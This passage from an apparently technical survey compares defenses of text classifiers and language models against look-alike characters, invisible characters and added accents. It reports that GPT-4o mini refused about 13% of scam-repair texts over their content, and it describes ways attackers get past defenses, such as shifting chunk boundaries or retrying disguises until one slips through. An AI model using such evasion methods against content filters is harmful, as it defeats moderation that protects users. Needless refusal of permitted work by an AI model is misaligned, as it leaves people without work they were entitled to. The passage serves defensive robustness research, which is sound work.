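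These marks are visible, unlike the attacks in earlier sections. To test whether people could still read the text, the team asked 194 people to judge whether twelve altered sentences were toxic. Between 80.4% and 99.5% of them judged each sentence correctly, including six sentences that the OCR-defended classifier got wrong. The marks would probably look odd in a bank's email but less so in a comment section.

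The attack doesn't contradict the theorem, because adding accents to a sentence changes its image. A table-based canonicalizer that keeps accents has the same weakness.

Boucher and colleagues recommend deleting the code points U+0300 to U+036F before rendering the text, and say this fully stops the attack. It does stop the marks they tested, but the range contains 112 code points, fewer than half of the 256 combining marks they count in Unicode. It also misses letters with a built-in accent, such as é (U+00E9). To close these gaps, a canonicalizer would have to apply NFD first and also delete the combining marks in other ranges, which would remove accents that Vietnamese and Yorùbá need.

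Drawing text also raises practical problems. The model takes images of a fixed size, so the program has to cut long texts into pieces, preferably without splitting a word. If it chooses the cuts by counting code points, an attacker can shift them by inserting invisible characters, and the guarantee fails because the images no longer match those of the original text.

### Models that read pixels

Some newer models skip OCR and work on the image directly. They handle look-alikes better than models that read raw text, but they still lose accuracy.

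Hu, Tai and colleagues (*MIXAR*, 2026) trained language models with up to half a billion parameters on pictures of text in eight languages. They replaced letters in English prompts with look-alikes from Unicode's confusables data, using only those that looked convincing in their fonts. With 10% of the letters replaced, the pixel models kept 54% to 83% of their original accuracy, compared with 26% to 56% for two models that use tokenizers.

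On one set of simple reasoning questions, the larger pixel model's accuracy fell from 34.6% to 11.4% when a fifth of the letters were replaced. The tokenizer models scored 8.0% and 4.2% at that level. With 40% of the letters replaced, the pixel models answered only several percent of the questions correctly, though a person could still read the prompts. The theorem applies only when the pictures are identical, and these differed slightly from the originals. Accuracy also dropped sharply when Hu and colleagues used a font that was missing from the training data.

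Speech systems show a similar pattern. *Pixel-TTS* (2026) tested a text-to-speech system that reads text as pixels. Its word error rate rose from 5.0% at the lowest rate of look-alike substitution tested to 34.9% at the highest, while the rate for a version that reads characters rose from 26.7% to 119.6%. *Pixel-KWS* (November 2026) tested a system that listens for a keyword the user has typed. With look-alikes, the pixel version lost 11.2 points on one test set and 2.2 on another, while the character version lost 31.3 and 25.2.

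*Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach* (2025) describes a model that draws each word as a separate picture. The result is encouraging, but the robustness test assumes that the altered sentence splits into the same tokens as the original. An attacker can break this assumption, because real look-alikes and invisible characters often change the split. The researchers leave that problem to future work.

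These comparisons also don't show whether pixel input works better than canonicalization, because Hu and colleagues gave the tokenizer models the attacked text without cleaning it first. A canonicalizer that covered all the substitutions would have kept those models at their clean accuracy no matter how many letters were changed.

### Repairing text with a language model

Another option is to train a model to guess what the writer meant. In *BitAbuse*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this on real scams. They started with 262,258 reports sent to a website about Bitcoin fraud and extracted 26,591 English sentences in which scammers had disguised some letters. They also used a program to disguise 298,989 undisguised sentences from the same reports. The table shows the percentage of words that each method got right.

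| Method | Real disguises | Real and artificial together |
|---|---|---|
| Table of look-alikes | 55.2% | 35.5% |
| OCR on each character | 65.3% | 34.5% |
| Spelling checker | 89.1% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.7% | 52.0% |
| Character-level BERT | 99.8% | 95.7% |

The gap between the table and BERT is large, but these percentages count every word in a sentence, not just the disguised ones. A table that did nothing would still get credit for the unaltered words, so the actual table's success rate on disguised words alone is probably lower than the reported percentage.

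The table was also a weak example of canonicalization. It came from Suzuki and colleagues' single-font list and lacked many of the scammers' characters. The scammers often put accents on vowels, as in "Bîtcoin". A canonicalizer can undo this by splitting off the accent and deleting it, but Lee and colleagues did not test a full canonicalizer with those steps.

GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, refused to process about 13% of the texts because of their content. It also sometimes added or dropped words, which shifted the rest of the sentence and made correct words count as wrong. Newer models may well do better.

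BERT's 99.8% accuracy on real scams may not carry over to new ones. After training on 1% of the real sentences, about 270, it got 97.0% of the words right, compared with 56.3% on the mixed set with the same share of training data. This suggests that the scam messages are highly repetitive, so the test sentences probably resembled the training sentences.

### Why the better score carries no guarantee

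A repair model $h$ gives the same guarantee as a canonicalizer only if $h(x') = h(x)$ for every permitted disguise $x'$ of a text $x$. A test score covers only the disguises in the test. BERT, for example, repaired "brute" as "broke" and a disguised "address" as "uddress". An attacker can try thousands of disguises of the same message and keep one that the model repairs wrongly.

Small error rates also add up over a sentence. If errors were independent, a model that gets 95.7% of words right would restore a whole 20-word sentence only about 41% of the time. A model that gets 99.8% of words right would do so about 97% of the time.

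Bhalerao and colleagues tried a softer kind of repair on Facebook posts. They described each word by how closely its spelling matches a few hundred reference words, so a small change in spelling changes the classifier's input only slightly. Their system had a lower AUROC than a standard method on ordinary posts (0.70 versus 0.76) but a higher one on disguised posts (0.67 versus 0.64). A small change in the input can still push a borderline post across the classifier's threshold, so this approach provides no guarantee either.

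A system can use learned repair and keep the guarantee if the canonicalizer runs first. The repair model is then part of $f$, so the theorem still holds, and the model can try to undo disguises that the canonicalizer doesn't merge. If the repair model runs first, it may turn two disguises of the same message into different words before the canonicalizer can merge them.

| Method | Guarantee | Coverage | Cost | Typical failure |
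|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canonicalization during use | Same answer for all strings it merges | Characters in its tables and rules | 0.19 points of detection in one English test, more damage in other languages | A look-alike missing from the table |
| Drawing the text and using OCR | Same answer for identical images | Anything the chosen font draws identically | 6.2% lower BLEU in the 2021 test, plus drawing time | Added accents, or look-alikes that differ slightly |
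| Model that reads pixels | Same answer for identical images | Anything the chosen font draws identically | A new model, trained on images | Unfamiliar fonts and slightly different look-alikes |
| Learned repair | None | Disguises similar to the training data | Training data and an extra model | A plausible but wrong word |
| Canonicalization, then learned repair | Same answer for all strings the canonicalizer merges | The canonicalizer's tables, plus some unlisted disguises | Both sets of costs | An unlisted disguise that the model repairs wrongly |
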